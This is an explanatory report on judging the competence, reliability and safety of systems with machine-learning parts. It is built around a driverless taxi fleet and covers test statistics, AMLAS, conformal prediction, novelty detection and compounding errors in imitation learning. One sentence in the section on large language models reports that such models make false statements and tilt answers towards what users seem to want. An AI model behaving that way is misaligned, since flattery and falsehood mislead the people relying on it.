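# Judging the competence of complex systems with AI-driven parts: what can and cannot be assessed today

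## What does it mean to judge the competence of a system with AI-driven parts?

A machine-learning component is software that engineers train on examples instead of writing rule by rule. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a study from the bodies that advise the US government on science and engineering, lists medical imaging, traffic control, avionics, mobile robots and self-driving vehicles among the uses of such components. Judging the competence of a system that contains them means using evidence to determine whether it will do its job well enough where people intend to use it.

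Engineers have judged machines without trained parts for decades, sometimes very successfully. The fatality risk on commercial jets in 2022 was 0.11 per million flights, so a person who flew every day could expect to go about 25,000 years before a fatal accident. The methods behind such figures start with a written list of what the aircraft must do. Engineers then work out what each part must do and check each part against its own list. Nobody knows how to write that list for a part that has to find people in a camera image. Training examples take the place of the specification, and the National Academies point out that they are always incomplete, since nobody can collect every input the sensors might produce. Engineers accept this because trained parts help machines to work in "open worlds", meaning surroundings, such as city streets, that nobody has fully mapped or modelled beforehand.

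### A detector, a taxi and a fleet

In a driverless taxi service, each car's software includes a pedestrian detector, which takes camera images and returns a list of boxes, each marking where it detects a person. The detector is a component, a part with a defined input and output. A tester can run it outside the car on stored images and count its mistakes.

The taxi is a system, the assembled product that acts in the world. Besides the detector, it has other sensors, software that plans a path, brakes, and a fallback function that stops the car when something breaks. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), the field's international vocabulary, defines a system as an arrangement of parts that together show a stated behaviour that the individual parts do not. Stopping for a pedestrian is such a behaviour, because it takes both the detector to find the person and the brakes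 to stop the car.

Suppose several hundred of these taxis operate in one city. Remote staff help the cars that get stuck, and the cars share the streets with buses, ambulances, cyclists and perhaps a rival company's driverless cars. This is a system of systems, meaning several independently built or run systems that affect one another, and nobody designed the whole. Twenty taxis might halt one behind another at a blocked junction and prevent an ambulance from getting past. Testing one taxi on an empty road would not have revealed this problem, because it depends on both the fleet and the street.

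Engineers call some of these arrangements complex. In the strict sense, a system is complex when its behaviour arises from interactions and a person could not predict it from knowledge of the parts and their interactions alone. City traffic is complex in this sense, because an engineer could know the taxi's software, the rules of the road and how drivers usually react to a braking car, and still not foresee the jam. A gearbox has many parts, but it is complicated rather than complex, because someone who knows the gears and how they mesh can work out what the output shaft will do.

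The Safety Critical Systems Club, a British network of safety engineers, uses the related word "emergent" in its *Guidance on the Through-Life Assurance of Engineered Complex Systems* (2026) for behaviours that nobody can explain by examining the individual components. This is a looser test, which stopping for a pedestrian might well pass even though the designers wanted that behaviour. Problems come from behaviour that nobody stated or foresaw, and it can arise without a whole fleet. *Closing the gaps* (Burton and McDermid, 2023) traces emergent complexity to rising automation and the use of AI in an open setting, with automated driving as its example. A single taxi in a crowded street may already be complex in the strict sense.

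The taxi service is also dynamic, meaning that it changes while people are assessing it. Its environment changes when there are roadworks or snow, or when a kind of scooter appears that did not exist when engineers gathered the training images. The other participants change too. Pedestrians who learn that the taxis always give way may start stepping out in front of them. The software has to change in response. According to the National Academies, when a new kind of vehicle appears on the streets, engineers need to collect data on it, retrain the perception software and adjust the controls, and they need to keep doing this for as long as the machine works in an open world. Each round makes the earlier evidence out of date, because a test report from March describes the software and the streets as they were in March.

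### Competent, reliable, safe, assured

An assessor has to distinguish between these words, even though they overlap in everyday speech, because one can apply to a taxi when the next does not.

Competence is the ability to do a defined task to a set standard in a defined setting, and it includes detecting when the machine has left that setting. For automated vehicles, the setting is called the operational design domain. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, defines it as the operating conditions a driving system is designed for, including weather, geography, time of day, roads and traffic. ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), the international standard for specifying these domains, covers both static and dynamic conditions. A driverless taxi has what the car industry calls Level 4 automation, which needs no human driver as long as the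 car stays inside its domain. That domain might be "streets inside the ring road, up to 50 km/h, day or night, dry or light rain".

BSI (2023) uses a separate term, target operational domain, for the real conditions where a vehicle will run, and notes that some of these may fall outside the design domain. For example, if fog forms inside the ring road, the taxi is outside its design domain even though it is still on its permitted streets. A competent taxi would detect the fog and stop taking passengers. But the National Academies warn that if the check for fog relies on a trained vision model, the check will make errors of its own.

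Reliability is the probability of working without failure for a stated time, distance or number of demands, under stated conditions. Failure here means losing the ability to perform as required. Suppose the taxi's detector misses one pedestrian in 100,000 on clear days and one in five in fog. It is reliable on clear days but incompetent in fog. The clear-day figure is accurate, but it doesn't measure performance in fog, and more clear-day driving would not reveal the problem. The standards call this a systematic failure, which recurs whenever the same conditions recur, so every taxi running the same software has the same weakness on the same foggy morning. Conversely, a detector that copes with fog but runs on a computer that crashes once a week is competent but unreliable.

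The National Academies define risk by how often harm occurs and how severe it is, and treat a system as safe when its risk is below the level that society tolerates in that context. Safety is therefore a matter of degree and is never perfect, and the tolerated level of risk changes. For example, the Wright brothers accepted risks that no airline passenger would accept now.

A taxi can be safe but useless. One that never leaves the depot harms no one but carries no passengers, and one that stops at every shadow is not much better. Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide from the UK's defence science laboratory, makes this point about machines that spend most of their time in a stationary safe state. Whether stopping is safe also depends on where the taxi is. The guide gives the middle lane of a motorway and a level crossing as examples of places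 where it is not.

A good score for the detector does not make the taxi safe either. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a paper on software that flags unfamiliar inputs, criticises a tendency to treat metrics as a guarantee of safety and observes that correct performance 99% of the time does not guarantee it. If a taxi passes 500 people in a day and its detector finds 99% of them, it misses five. The percentage is the same whether all five were standing behind railings or one was stepping off the kerb. Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025), in *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments*, similarly criticise assurance work that concentrates on overall performance metrics. In their example, an autonomous ship operates within a maritime system of ports and other services, and a score for the ship's software leaves these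 out.

Unlike the other three, assurance describes what people are entitled to believe about the taxi. ISO/IEC/IEEE define it as grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved. A taxi may be safe but unassured if nobody yet has good reason to think it is safe. Assurance does not guarantee that the claim is true, and it takes more than favourable results. Dstl advises assessors to try to make the machine misbehave, and suspects that anyone who finds no negative evidence has not looked hard enough. Greater exposure requires more assurance, so a handful of taxis on a month's trial need less than thousands in service for years. Engineers usually set out the evidence and reasoning in a structured argument called a safety case.

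The standard requires a claim to be true or false and to state a property, limits on that property's value, the uncertainty, the period and the conditions. For the detector, an engineer might write, "Over the next six months, in dry daylight inside the ring road, the detector will report at least 99.9% of pedestrians within 40 metres, and we accept a 5% chance of being wrong about that." The numbers are open to debate, but a tester knows what to measure. An equivalent claim for the fleet is much harder to write. "The taxis will not make the city's streets more dangerous" is a reasonable goal, but it doesn't specify whose danger is meant, what it is compared with, or what period it covers, and a period is hard to set if the software changes every few weeks.

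Even a well-formed claim can rest on a flawed argument. Assurance uncertainty is a lack of knowledge about whether an assurance argument is complete and valid. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, expect some of it to remain whatever assessors do, because the machine and its surroundings are complex.

### The ladder of things to assure

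Dstl's guide conveniently outlines the work. It starts with the data and widens to everything the finished machine will encounter, and the questions change as the scope widens.

| Rung | In the taxi service | What an assessor asks |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Street images for training and testing the detector | Do the examples show the behaviour the engineers want, with correct labels, on streets like these? Could anyone have tampered with them? |
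| Algorithm | The pedestrian detector | What does the taxi need from the detector, and do enough tests on the right kinds of input show that it delivers? |
| Integration | The connections between cameras, detector, monitor and brakes | What happens when a camera fails, an image does not match the training data, or the detector's output is wrong? |
| System | One taxi | Do the engineers understand where the taxi will drive and what "safe" means there, and does the taxi behave accordingly? |
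| System of systems | The fleet, its remote staff and the city's traffic | What happens when these meet that would not happen to any of them alone, and which one should change if the result is bad? |

The guide also covers the requirements and the computing hardware, and it treats hostile attack as a problem at every level. Hardware matters partly because a correct decision to swerve is useless if it comes too late to avoid the collision. The computer in the car also often represents numbers less precisely than the machines that trained the model, so laboratory results may not hold exactly on the road.

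On the data rung, Dstl compares testing to an examination. Test images must differ from the training images, so that the algorithm hasn't already seen the answers, but they must also be related to them, just as a student of French should be examined in French and not art history. The algorithm rung calls for tests on inputs the detector should expect in normal use, inputs a faulty camera might send, and inputs an attacker might send. Assessors also need to know which mistakes matter most, since missing a pedestrian has different consequences from detecting one who isn't there.

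Engineers can reduce the assurance the detector needs, though not eliminate it, by how they integrate it into the car. For example, a simple monitor of conventional design might catch a bad output and stop the car. Engineers disagree about how far this approach can go, with some wanting to assure the model and others the system around it.

Two older engineering terms are useful for judging the whole taxi. Verification checks a product against its specification, and validation checks it against what its users need. A taxi could pass verification and fail validation if its specification left out sheep on the road or worn lane markings. Dstl wants the description of the environment to cover unexpected things that may be there and expected things that may be missing. It also puts a high value on requirements of the form "the system should always" or "the system should never". It counts bystanders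 among the people the assessment must protect, since they bear some of the risk and get less of the benefit.

The top level covers two cases. In the first, designers meant several machines to work together, so assessors have to explore their combined behaviour, which gets exponentially harder with each added machine. In the second, the machines only operate in the same place, and the results may surprise everyone. Two companies' taxis, for example, might each work well alone but block each other at a narrow bridge. Programming every car to give way does not solve the problem, because inaction can be as dangerous as interference. Dstl concluded in 2021 that there were "no good answers" yet to the questions of who is at fault in such cases and who should rewrite their software.

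### The claim under examination

That conclusion is close to a view often heard in the field, roughly that engineers can address the competence and reliability of an AI-driven component, but nobody can yet assess the behaviour of the changing, interacting system around it.

Practitioners have said things much like the second half. The Safety Critical Systems Club's Safer Complex Systems Working Group states that engineers do not currently assess and manage complex interactions and emergent behaviours sufficiently. Its February 2026 guidance says that "traditional" tools and techniques cannot adequately analyse today's complex systems. Both statements are more careful than the popular version, since "not sufficiently" is weaker than "not at all" and the guidance goes on to describe tools that could replace or supplement the traditional ones.

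Both halves of the claim are disputed. Burton and Herd (2023) report significant debate over whether anyone can make a convincing safety argument at all for a component such as a camera-based obstacle detector. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World-first comprehensive safety argument to assure AI* presents work from its joint centre with the University of York that claims to bring together the entire safety argument for the whole system, including its social setting.

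## What can be established about a machine-learning component on its own?

The pedestrian detector is the easiest part of the taxi service to test, because a tester can compare the boxes it draws with the people who were there. The value of the resulting error count depends on how the tester chose the images. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, distinguishes debug testing, which looks for failures so that engineers can fix them, from acceptance testing, which treats the software as if it were already in service to estimate how often it will fail there. Zhao compares debug testing to driving practice, where an instructor keeps returning to the manoeuvres a learner finds hard, and acceptance testing to the driving examination.

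A detector that fails on a third of the images in a debug test may do well on ordinary streets, because the tester picked those images for their difficulty. The number of known faults is also a poor guide to reliability. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM software products in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years. Removing a hundred of those faults would prevent one failure in 50 years, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten in the same period.

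### Estimating how often the detector fails

An acceptance test starts from a claim, such as the earlier one that the detector reports at least 99.9% of nearby pedestrians in dry daylight, with a 5% chance of being wrong. The engineers still have to decide what counts as reporting a pedestrian. For example, they must decide whether a box around one leg is enough, and whether the detector has to find the person in every image or at least once in half a second.

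They then collect test cases according to the operational profile, which describes how often each kind of input occurs in real use. If a tenth of the pedestrians the taxis pass are children, a tenth of the test cases show children. Someone has to identify and count the failures, usually by comparing the outputs with hand-drawn labels.

Suppose the test contains 20,000 pedestrians and the detector misses 12. Its recall, the share of real pedestrians that it finds, is 99.94%. The true recall might be lower, because the detector may have missed fewer pedestrians than usual by chance. If each pedestrian is an independent trial with the same chance of a miss, a standard calculation puts the miss rate below 0.097% with 95% confidence, and the claim passes. With 13 misses, the limit rises to 0.103% and the claim fails, although recall drops only to 99.935%.

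*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) gives a rule for planning the size of such a test. For rare failures, it puts the confidence interval at p ± z√(p/n), where p is the measured failure rate, n is the number of random test cases and z is a constant that depends on the confidence required (1.96 for 95%). A margin of d therefore requires z²p/d² cases. To measure a failure rate of one in 1,000 to within half of its value, a tester needs about 15,400 cases, and halving that margin requires four times as many.

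All of this depends on conditions that are easy to break. Zhao warns that a test profile that differs from real use biases the estimate, that wrong labels create false precision, and that dependence between cases can make 2,000 observations only as informative as far fewer independent ones. If the 20,000 pedestrians came from video, with each person in 50 successive frames, the test covered only 400 people. The result also applies only to a particular use. Two cities could run identical software and get different failure rates because one has more fog.

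### Weighting each failure by how often its input occurs

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, build the operational profile into the formula itself. They divide the space of possible inputs into cells. For each cell they estimate the probability that the next input falls there and the probability that the model misclassifies an input from that cell. They multiply the two and add up the products. An invented example with only three cells shows the arithmetic:

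| Cell | Share of inputs | Failure probability in the cell | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 0.001 | 0.0008 |
| B | 18% | 0.005 | 0.0009 |
| C | 2% | 0.100 | 0.0020 |
| Total | 100% | | 0.0037 |

Cell C receives one input in fifty but accounts for more than half of the failures. If its share of inputs rose to 10% and A's fell by the same amount, the overall failure rate would more than triple to 0.0116, with no change to the model.

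Real cells are much smaller than this. Each one holds inputs so alike that they should all have the same correct label. Dong and colleagues choose the cell size by measuring how close together differently labelled examples lie in the data. They generate random variations within each cell and count how many the model gets wrong. On a toy problem, where each input was a point in a square, they used 62,500 cells and estimated a 0.49% chance of failure on a random input. Weighting all cells equally would have given 0.30%, because the model made most of its mistakes near the boundary between the two classes, where inputs were also most common.

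The ordinary test error on the same problem was 1.8%, so the elaborate method made the model look better. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the model being robust. The result also calls for caution because many cells contain no labelled data. For those cells, the method takes a majority vote among the model's own predictions and treats the winner as correct, which would count errors as successes wherever the model is consistently wrong. Dong and colleagues accept that treating the vote as correct is a strong assumption if the model performs really badly in some regions.

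This method is harder to apply to photographs because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of values in the input, and a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has nearly 200,000. The researchers therefore used a second network to compress each image to eight numbers, estimated the frequencies in that compressed form and tested a sample of neighbourhoods. They tried this on a simulated underwater vehicle and on a real wheeled robot that had to recognise traffic signs. For the robot, they also trained a version of the model on deliberately disturbed images, which usually makes a model more robust. That version's average precision, a standard score for detectors, was about 0.81, compared with 0.98 for the original, and they warn that a loss this large can make a detector less reliable overall.

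The method also assumes that the collected images reflect real use, whereas developers usually balance their training sets so that rare categories are well represented. It covers only classification, so separate measures are needed for whether the box is in the right place, whether it arrives in time and whether the software keeps track of the person from one image to the next.

Larger compartments give up some of this precision but are easier to fill with data. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) keeps a separate record for each combination of weather and light. It trains a recent object detector on a public collection of 100,000 street images and scores it on every person in the validation set. The detector found 16,101 of 24,650 people, or 65%. This was a research model tested on difficult images, so the result is not an estimate for a commercial taxi. Recall, the share of people found,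 was also 65% on clear days but fell to 58% on rainy nights. In fog at dawn or dusk, the detector found 5 of 22 people.

Twenty-two people are too few to change the overall figure noticeably or to estimate recall in fog precisely. Even if the sightings were independent, the 95% interval around 5 out of 22 would run from about 8% to 45%. Herd and colleagues treat fog mainly as a condition in which to collect more data or restrict deployment. But the upper end of the interval is well below 65%, which is already good evidence that the detector is worse in fog. They had only one example of a truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it.

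### When the test evidence is itself in doubt

An interval of this kind covers only the random variation from sampling. It doesn't account for the possibility that the labels are wrong or that the test images don't resemble the streets. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti add both doubts to the assessment of a component that passes 39,800 of 40,000 tests, a recall of 99.5% against a target of 98%. The usual interval extends less than a tenth of a percentage point either side, so the component seems to pass easily. With both doubts included, the estimate drops to 98.76% and the lower end of the interval falls below 98%, so the same test results no longer support the claim that the component meets its target.

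The calculation draws on work by Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024), who use subjective logic, a form of probability that divides an assessor's opinion into belief, disbelief and "don't know". Doubt about the evidence moves weight from the first two into "don't know". A simplified version gives a drop of the same size. If 1.5% of the weight moves into "don't know" and is then split evenly between success and failure, the estimate becomes 0.985 × 99.5% + 0.75%, or 98.76%. By the formula Herd and colleagues use, an assessor with 1.5% "don't know" is as uncertain as someone who has run only about 130 tests. A small doubt about the data can therefore cancel most of the benefit of a huge test set, and running more tests of the same kind won't restore it.

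Fraunhofer's *Machine learning metrics as indicator for AI safety* gives an example from Herd and Burton's *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, in which the measured recall was 98%. A first cautious estimate lowered this to 96%, and allowing for errors in the model's confidence scores lowered it to about 95%. The weakness of these corrections is that somebody has to decide how much to trust the labels. That is often a matter of judgement, although a second team could relabel a sample and measure the disagreement.

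### AMLAS: building the argument for a component

An argument has to connect a number to what the taxi needs. The best-known method for building such an argument is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which the University of York published in 2021. Each of its six stages yields a piece of written argument as well as the products in the table, and together these pieces of argument form the component's part of the safety case.

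| Stage | What the engineers do for the detector | What they have at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Work out from the car's hazard analysis what the car needs from the detector | Safety requirements for the component |
| Safety requirements | Turn those into terms that a tester can check on a model, such as recall at a given distance in a given range of light | Requirements for performance and robustness, with a check that they capture the original need |
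| Data management | Specify and gather images, and check that they are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | Separate data for development, internal tests and verification, with a justification |
| Model learning | Choose a type of model, train it and test it | The trained model, a log of design decisions and internal test results |
| Model verification | Test the model against its requirements on data the developers have not used, and prove properties where they can | Verification results and a log of how the team got them |
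| Deployment | Install the model in the car's software and plan for bad outputs | Integration test results and a log of erroneous behaviour |

Engineers move back and forth between the stages. If the model misses its target in fog, they may need more foggy images, a different model or a narrower requirement. AMLAS requires them to write down why they believe the data are complete, which exposes gaps that a recall figure alone would not show. It doesn't specify the target or how many foggy images are enough. It also starts from the car's safety requirements, so a hazard that the car's designers overlooked will be missing from the detector's requirements too.

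### Guarantees about individual predictions

Testing estimates an average. Some techniques aim at a stronger statement about a particular image.

Robustness verification can sometimes prove that small changes to an image won't change the label a network gives it. An engineer picks an image and a limit on how much each pixel may change, for instance by 2 brightness levels out of 255. A mathematical solver then either proves that the network gives the same label to every image within the limit or reports that it might not. Testing couldn't prove this because there are far too many possible images to try. But according to Dong and colleagues, the solvers scale poorly to larger models and inputs. Another approach, which needs less computation, samples disturbed images and estimates what proportion of them change the label. This shows how fragile the model is but doesn't prove that it is robust.

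The proof covers only the network, not the car that brakes on its output, and it shows that the network's answers are consistent, not that they are correct. Dong and colleagues give the example of a classifier that answers "dog" to every picture, which is perfectly robust but quite unreliable. A proof also covers only images close to the ones the engineer checked, and it assumes that the disturbances that matter are small changes to pixels, whereas fog changes nearly every pixel by a lot.

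A model can also report how uncertain it is. It is calibrated if its confidence scores match its results, so that nine in ten of the boxes it scores at 0.9 really contain a pedestrian. Engineers can check this on held-out data and correct the scores if they are off. Calibration applies to groups of predictions on data like those in the check, and doesn't guarantee that the model is right about any one box. A calibrated model can also be useless. If 70% of all candidate boxes contain a pedestrian, a model that scores every box at 0.7 is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help identify which ones do. For safety-critical use, the National Academies want a stronger guarantee that low reported uncertainty on an individual input means high accuracy. They list this as a subject for research.

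Conformal prediction gives a guarantee by returning a set of labels, such as "pedestrian or cyclist", instead of a single label. Engineers set aside, say, 999 labelled examples that the model did not train on. For each example, they compute a score for how badly the model's output fits the true label, then sort the scores from best to worst. If they want the set to contain the true label 99% of the time, they use the 990th score as the cut-off. For a new image, the set includes every label whose score is no worse than the cut-off.

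This works because, if the new image comes from the same source as the other 999, its true label's score is equally likely to land in any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. It therefore lands in the first 990 places, and the set contains the true label, at least 99% of the time. This holds for any model, but a poor model produces large sets, and a set that contains both "pedestrian" and "lamp post" isn't enough to determine whether the taxi should brake.

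The argument does require exchangeability, which means the new image could have swapped places with any of the old ones without changing the probabilities. A new camera or the first snow of winter breaks this condition. The 99% is an average over all images. If one image in a hundred shows fog, the sets could be wrong for every foggy image and right for all the others, and the guarantee would still hold.

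### Detecting the edge of competence

All these methods work best on inputs like those the engineers already have, so a competent component also needs a way to detect inputs that are different. The National Academies call this competence modelling and give the example of a medical system that should detect when an X-ray shows a new disease that was absent from its training.

The usual tool is an out-of-distribution detector, which scores how much each input differs from the training data and flags those that score above a threshold. Researchers often report results at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs. With a camera that takes ten images a second, this would mean a false alarm every two seconds on average. A taxi would therefore need a looser threshold or a rule that ignores isolated flags, and either would let more unfamiliar inputs through. The component being monitored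 can also be right about an unfamiliar input and wrong about a familiar one. For example, a pedestrian detector may recognise a person in a carnival costume but miss an ordinary one in a grey coat.

Novelty detection is hard to test because nobody has a representative sample of unfamiliar inputs. The National Academies point out that it assumes the training data vary in all the important ways in which new inputs will differ, and that engineers cannot check this assumption before deployment. A network trained on vehicles of many colours but few shapes may never have learned to measure shape, so it could fail to flag a scooter with an unusual shape.

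A trained skill can be narrow. A drone with a controller trained by trial and error beat the Swiss drone-racing champion by half a second. But National Academies members note that human champions easily outperformed it after a slight change to the track. Its lap times on the original track did not show this weakness.

For machines that plan, researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder have proposed factorised machine self-confidence, which judges how well a task will go by five factors: whether the machine has interpreted the user's task correctly, whether its model of the world fits, how good its planning method is for this problem, what results to expect, and how it did on similar tasks before. Expected results are the easiest to calculate. A self-driving taxi could simulate its planned route 1,000 times and compare the spread of arrival times with the latest time the passenger will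 accept.

But the simulations run in the taxi's own model of the city. If that model leaves out a street market, all 1,000 runs will go smoothly and the calculated confidence will be high. The fit of the world model is therefore a separate factor, and it is much harder to quantify.

### The gap between 97% and one in a billion

The National Academies found in 2025 that current machine-learning components fall short of safety-critical standards, because the components rely on statistical assumptions that discount rare events and cannot guarantee consistent performance in all operating conditions. To show the size of the gap, they contrast the 97.0% accuracy of the best image classifier on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with a common requirement for an error rate of one in a billion (10⁻⁹). They conclude that existing machine-learning methods alone cannot close this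 gap.

The comparison is weaker than it looks. The 97.0% comes from a 2019 paper and counts a photograph as correctly labelled if the right label is among the model's five best guesses. When only the top guess counts, the figure is about 84%. The accuracy is also per image, while the National Academies give no unit for the 10⁻⁹. In civil aviation, 10⁻⁹ is the familiar target for catastrophic failures per flight hour. Zhao notes that metrics per input and metrics per hour are not interchangeable.

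To convert an error rate per image into a rate of dangerous failures per hour, an engineer has to assume something about how errors cluster. At ten images a second, a 3% error rate means about 1,080 wrong images an hour, but a single wrong image rarely matters if the next one is right. Suppose that only ten misses in a row are dangerous. If the misses were independent, such a run would occur about twice in 100 billion hours, which comfortably meets the aviation target. But images taken within a second show nearly the same scene, so a detector that misses a person in one is likely to miss them in the next. The true rate of dangerous failures lies somewhere between two per 100 billion hours and 1,080 per hour, and an engineer can't determine it from the accuracy figure alone.

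The National Academies' finding holds despite this objection, because it rests mainly on the lack of guarantees across the whole domain. The Academies want components whose accuracy is verified everywhere in that domain, and nothing described above provides this for a detector on open streets. Engineers can establish how often a frozen model fails at a well-defined task if the inputs come from a known and stable source and failures are common enough to show up in a test of practical size. It is fair to call that question "addressed", but the word is too strong for rare failures, unfamiliar inputs and models that change every month.

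### Large general-purpose models as components

Even the narrower version is hard to sustain for general-purpose models. Suppose the taxi company adds a large language model that turns passengers' spoken requests into instructions for the car. The National Academies judged that such models, as of the end of 2024, fell short of safety standards. The models and their training data were so large that it was virtually impossible to trace an error to its cause. The models also produced false statements and shifted their answers towards what the user seemed to want.

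Zhao argues that the old definition of reliability still applies to these models, but that the modelling becomes harder. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) applies the definition to a stated number of future tasks, each drawn independently from a given operational profile. A model that handles 99.5% of tasks correctly has only a 61% chance of completing 100 without a mistake.

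A language model's answers to a passenger are probably not independent, because what the passenger said earlier in the conversation affects later answers. People can ask to stop at the pharmacy in hundreds of ways, and rewording a request can change the response even when the meaning stays the same. Deciding what counts as a failure is also harder when another language model does the judging, because it makes mistakes too.

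*More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) addresses part of this by grouping requests of similar difficulty and estimating a failure probability for each group. If the company has only a short log of passenger requests, the method gives a range for the overall failure rate instead of a single figure, and the range narrows as the log grows. This is the approach of Dong and colleagues with the uncertainty about use made explicit. Zhao's own proposals for the wider problem are a research plan, and nobody has yet validated them together from end to end. Zhao also cautions that accurate responses alone do not show that a workflow is reliable when the model looks up information, operates other software or hands its work to a person for review.

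## Why do results for the parts not add up to a result for the whole?

A driverless car contains many trained parts besides the pedestrian detector. The National Academies describe a typical architecture with eight vision components in the perception stage alone. Their outputs go to further modules that combine them, work out where the car is and plan its path. Suppose each of the eight is right 99% of the time. If they all fail at the same moments, all eight are right at once 99% of the time, but if no two ever fail together, this drops to 92%. The eight test results don't show where in that range the car falls, or which errors would hurt anyone.

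A single taxi can also fail while every part works as specified. Burton and McDermid call a failure that comes from interactions among the parts, or between the parts and their surroundings, a "systemic failure". In traditional safety analyses, engineers start from a broken component and trace the consequences, so they can easily overlook a failure in which nothing is broken.

### Misses that fall on the same person

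Suppose the detector misses a pedestrian in 0.5% of frames, each pedestrian is in view for ten frames, and the taxi risks hitting the pedestrian only if the detector misses all ten. If the misses are independent, the chance of this is 0.005¹⁰, or about once in 10²³ encounters. But the error rate per frame would be the same if the detector missed one pedestrian in 200 in all ten frames and never missed the others.

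As the previous section noted, misses in successive frames tend to cluster, and even a little clustering can greatly increase the chance of missing a pedestrian entirely. With ten frames for each of 10,000 pedestrians, there are 100,000 frames, and the detector misses the pedestrian in 500 of them. Suppose that ten of those misses belong to one person whom it cannot recognise, and the other 490 are scattered at random. Only 2% of the misses are clustered, but the taxi fails to see one pedestrian in 10,000, and the scattered misses add practically nothing to that rate.

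Errors can cluster because trained models sometimes rely on accidental clues. The National Academies describe a system for telling bears from dogs that used snow in the background as critical evidence for bears. A pedestrian detector that relied on visible legs would miss a man in a long robe in every frame.

Counting the people a detector misses in every frame is a better measure than counting the individual frames it misses, but it requires more testing. If the detector misses one person in 10,000 this way, a test with 20,000 pedestrians would include only about two such people.

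The effect of a miss also depends on the part that receives the detector's output, so a detector with higher recall can make for a worse car. Suppose the taxi's tracking software accepts an object as real only after three detections in a row, so that the car doesn't brake for every false alarm. Over ten frames, one detector misses a pedestrian in the first four and finds her in the next six. Its recall is 60%, and the tracker accepts her at the seventh frame. Another detector misses her in every third frame. Its recall is 70%, but it never detects her three times in a row, so the tracker never accepts her.

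### Errors that change the next input

When a tester runs the detector on stored images, a miss has no effect on the next image. On the road, the taxi doesn't slow down after a miss, so the next image shows the pedestrian closer than if a human driver had seen her and braked. If the training images came from cars with careful human drivers, few of them will look like this.

Ross and Bagnell studied this problem in models that learn to copy an expert (*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, 2010). Engineers might, for example, train a model to steer a taxi using recordings of what human drivers saw and did. They can then measure the model's error rate ε, the share of recorded situations in which it chooses a different action from the human. If mistakes had no effect on later inputs, a drive of T steps would contain Tε mistakes on average. Ross and Bagnell showed that the average can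 be as high as T²ε when the model drives.

At ten steps a second, a ten-second drive has T = 100 steps. If the error rate ε is 0.001, Tε is 0.1, which means one mistake in every ten drives, and T²ε is 10, which means up to ten mistakes in each drive. Doubling the length of the drive doubles Tε and quadruples T²ε.

The bound contains a square because the model cannot recover from a mistake. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives an informal derivation. The model makes its first mistake at step t with probability ε(1−ε)^(t−1). If every later step is also wrong, there are T−t+1 wrong steps. Multiplying the two and summing over all t gives the expected number of wrong steps, which cannot exceed T²ε. In the example above, the sum is about 4.9, so the bound of 10 is roughly twice the expected number even when the model never recovers. About nine in ten drives contain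 no mistake, and the others average about 50 wrong steps each.

The extra cost grows with the square of T only in the worst case. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that this does happen in some tasks, and show when it doesn't. Let u be the most that a single mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If engineers measure ε in the situations the model itself gets into, rather than those the expert got into, the extra cost is at most uTε. If an expert could always undo a mistake at a cost of at most five steps, the bound in the example would be 0.5. But if one mistake can ruin the rest of the drive, u is about as large as T, and the bound again grows with the square of T.

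Their training method, DAgger, follows from this. The expert drives first, and the engineers train a model on the recording. The model then does some of the driving, and the expert supplies the correct action for every situation it gets into. The engineers add these examples to the old ones, train again and repeat. Ross and colleagues tested the method on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros., and it did better than earlier approaches on both.

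A half-trained taxi can't learn by making mistakes on a public street, as a half-trained player can in a game, so the taxi company would need a simulator or a very attentive safety driver. The guarantee also only compares the system with the best model of its type, judged in hindsight. It is of little use if even that model often goes wrong, and *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) cautions that the performance of such a benchmark is difficult to evaluate.

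### Open-loop scores and closed-loop driving

A test on recorded drives is called open-loop, because the model's outputs don't affect what it receives next. At each step the model proposes a path, the tester compares it with what the human driver did, and the recording continues along the human's path. In a closed-loop test, the model drives a real or simulated car, so its outputs affect its later inputs.

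Open-loop and closed-loop tests can rank the same models in opposite orders. Suppose that at each step planner A steers 2 centimetres to the left of the human's line, while planner B errs by 5 centimetres, alternately to the left and right. A does better in an open-loop test, with an average error of 2 centimetres against 5, because each step starts again from the human's position. In a closed loop, A's errors add up. If nothing corrects them, the car is 2 metres too far left after 100 steps, which on many streets puts it in the oncoming lane. B is never more than 5 centimetres off.

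Open-loop scores can also be too harsh. If the human driver overtook a cyclist and the planner would have waited behind, the tester counts an error at every step of the manoeuvre, although both choices were safe. An open-loop score is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on how well the car will drive. Open-loop tests are still useful for finding faults, because testers can easily repeat them on the same data.

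Closed-loop testing includes the feedback, but results from a simulator may not hold in the real world. The National Academies warn of a mismatch between simulated and real data, and also that controllers trained by trial and error can be highly effective and still become unstable, which leads to crashes. Rueß (2022), in *Systems Challenges for Trustworthy Embodied Systems*, similarly expects that machines may behave in unexpected and even emergent ways when engineers move them from virtual training to the physical world. A good closed-loop result in a simulator is evidence of how the taxi behaves in that simulator, and applying it to the street requires further justification.

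### What nobody wrote down

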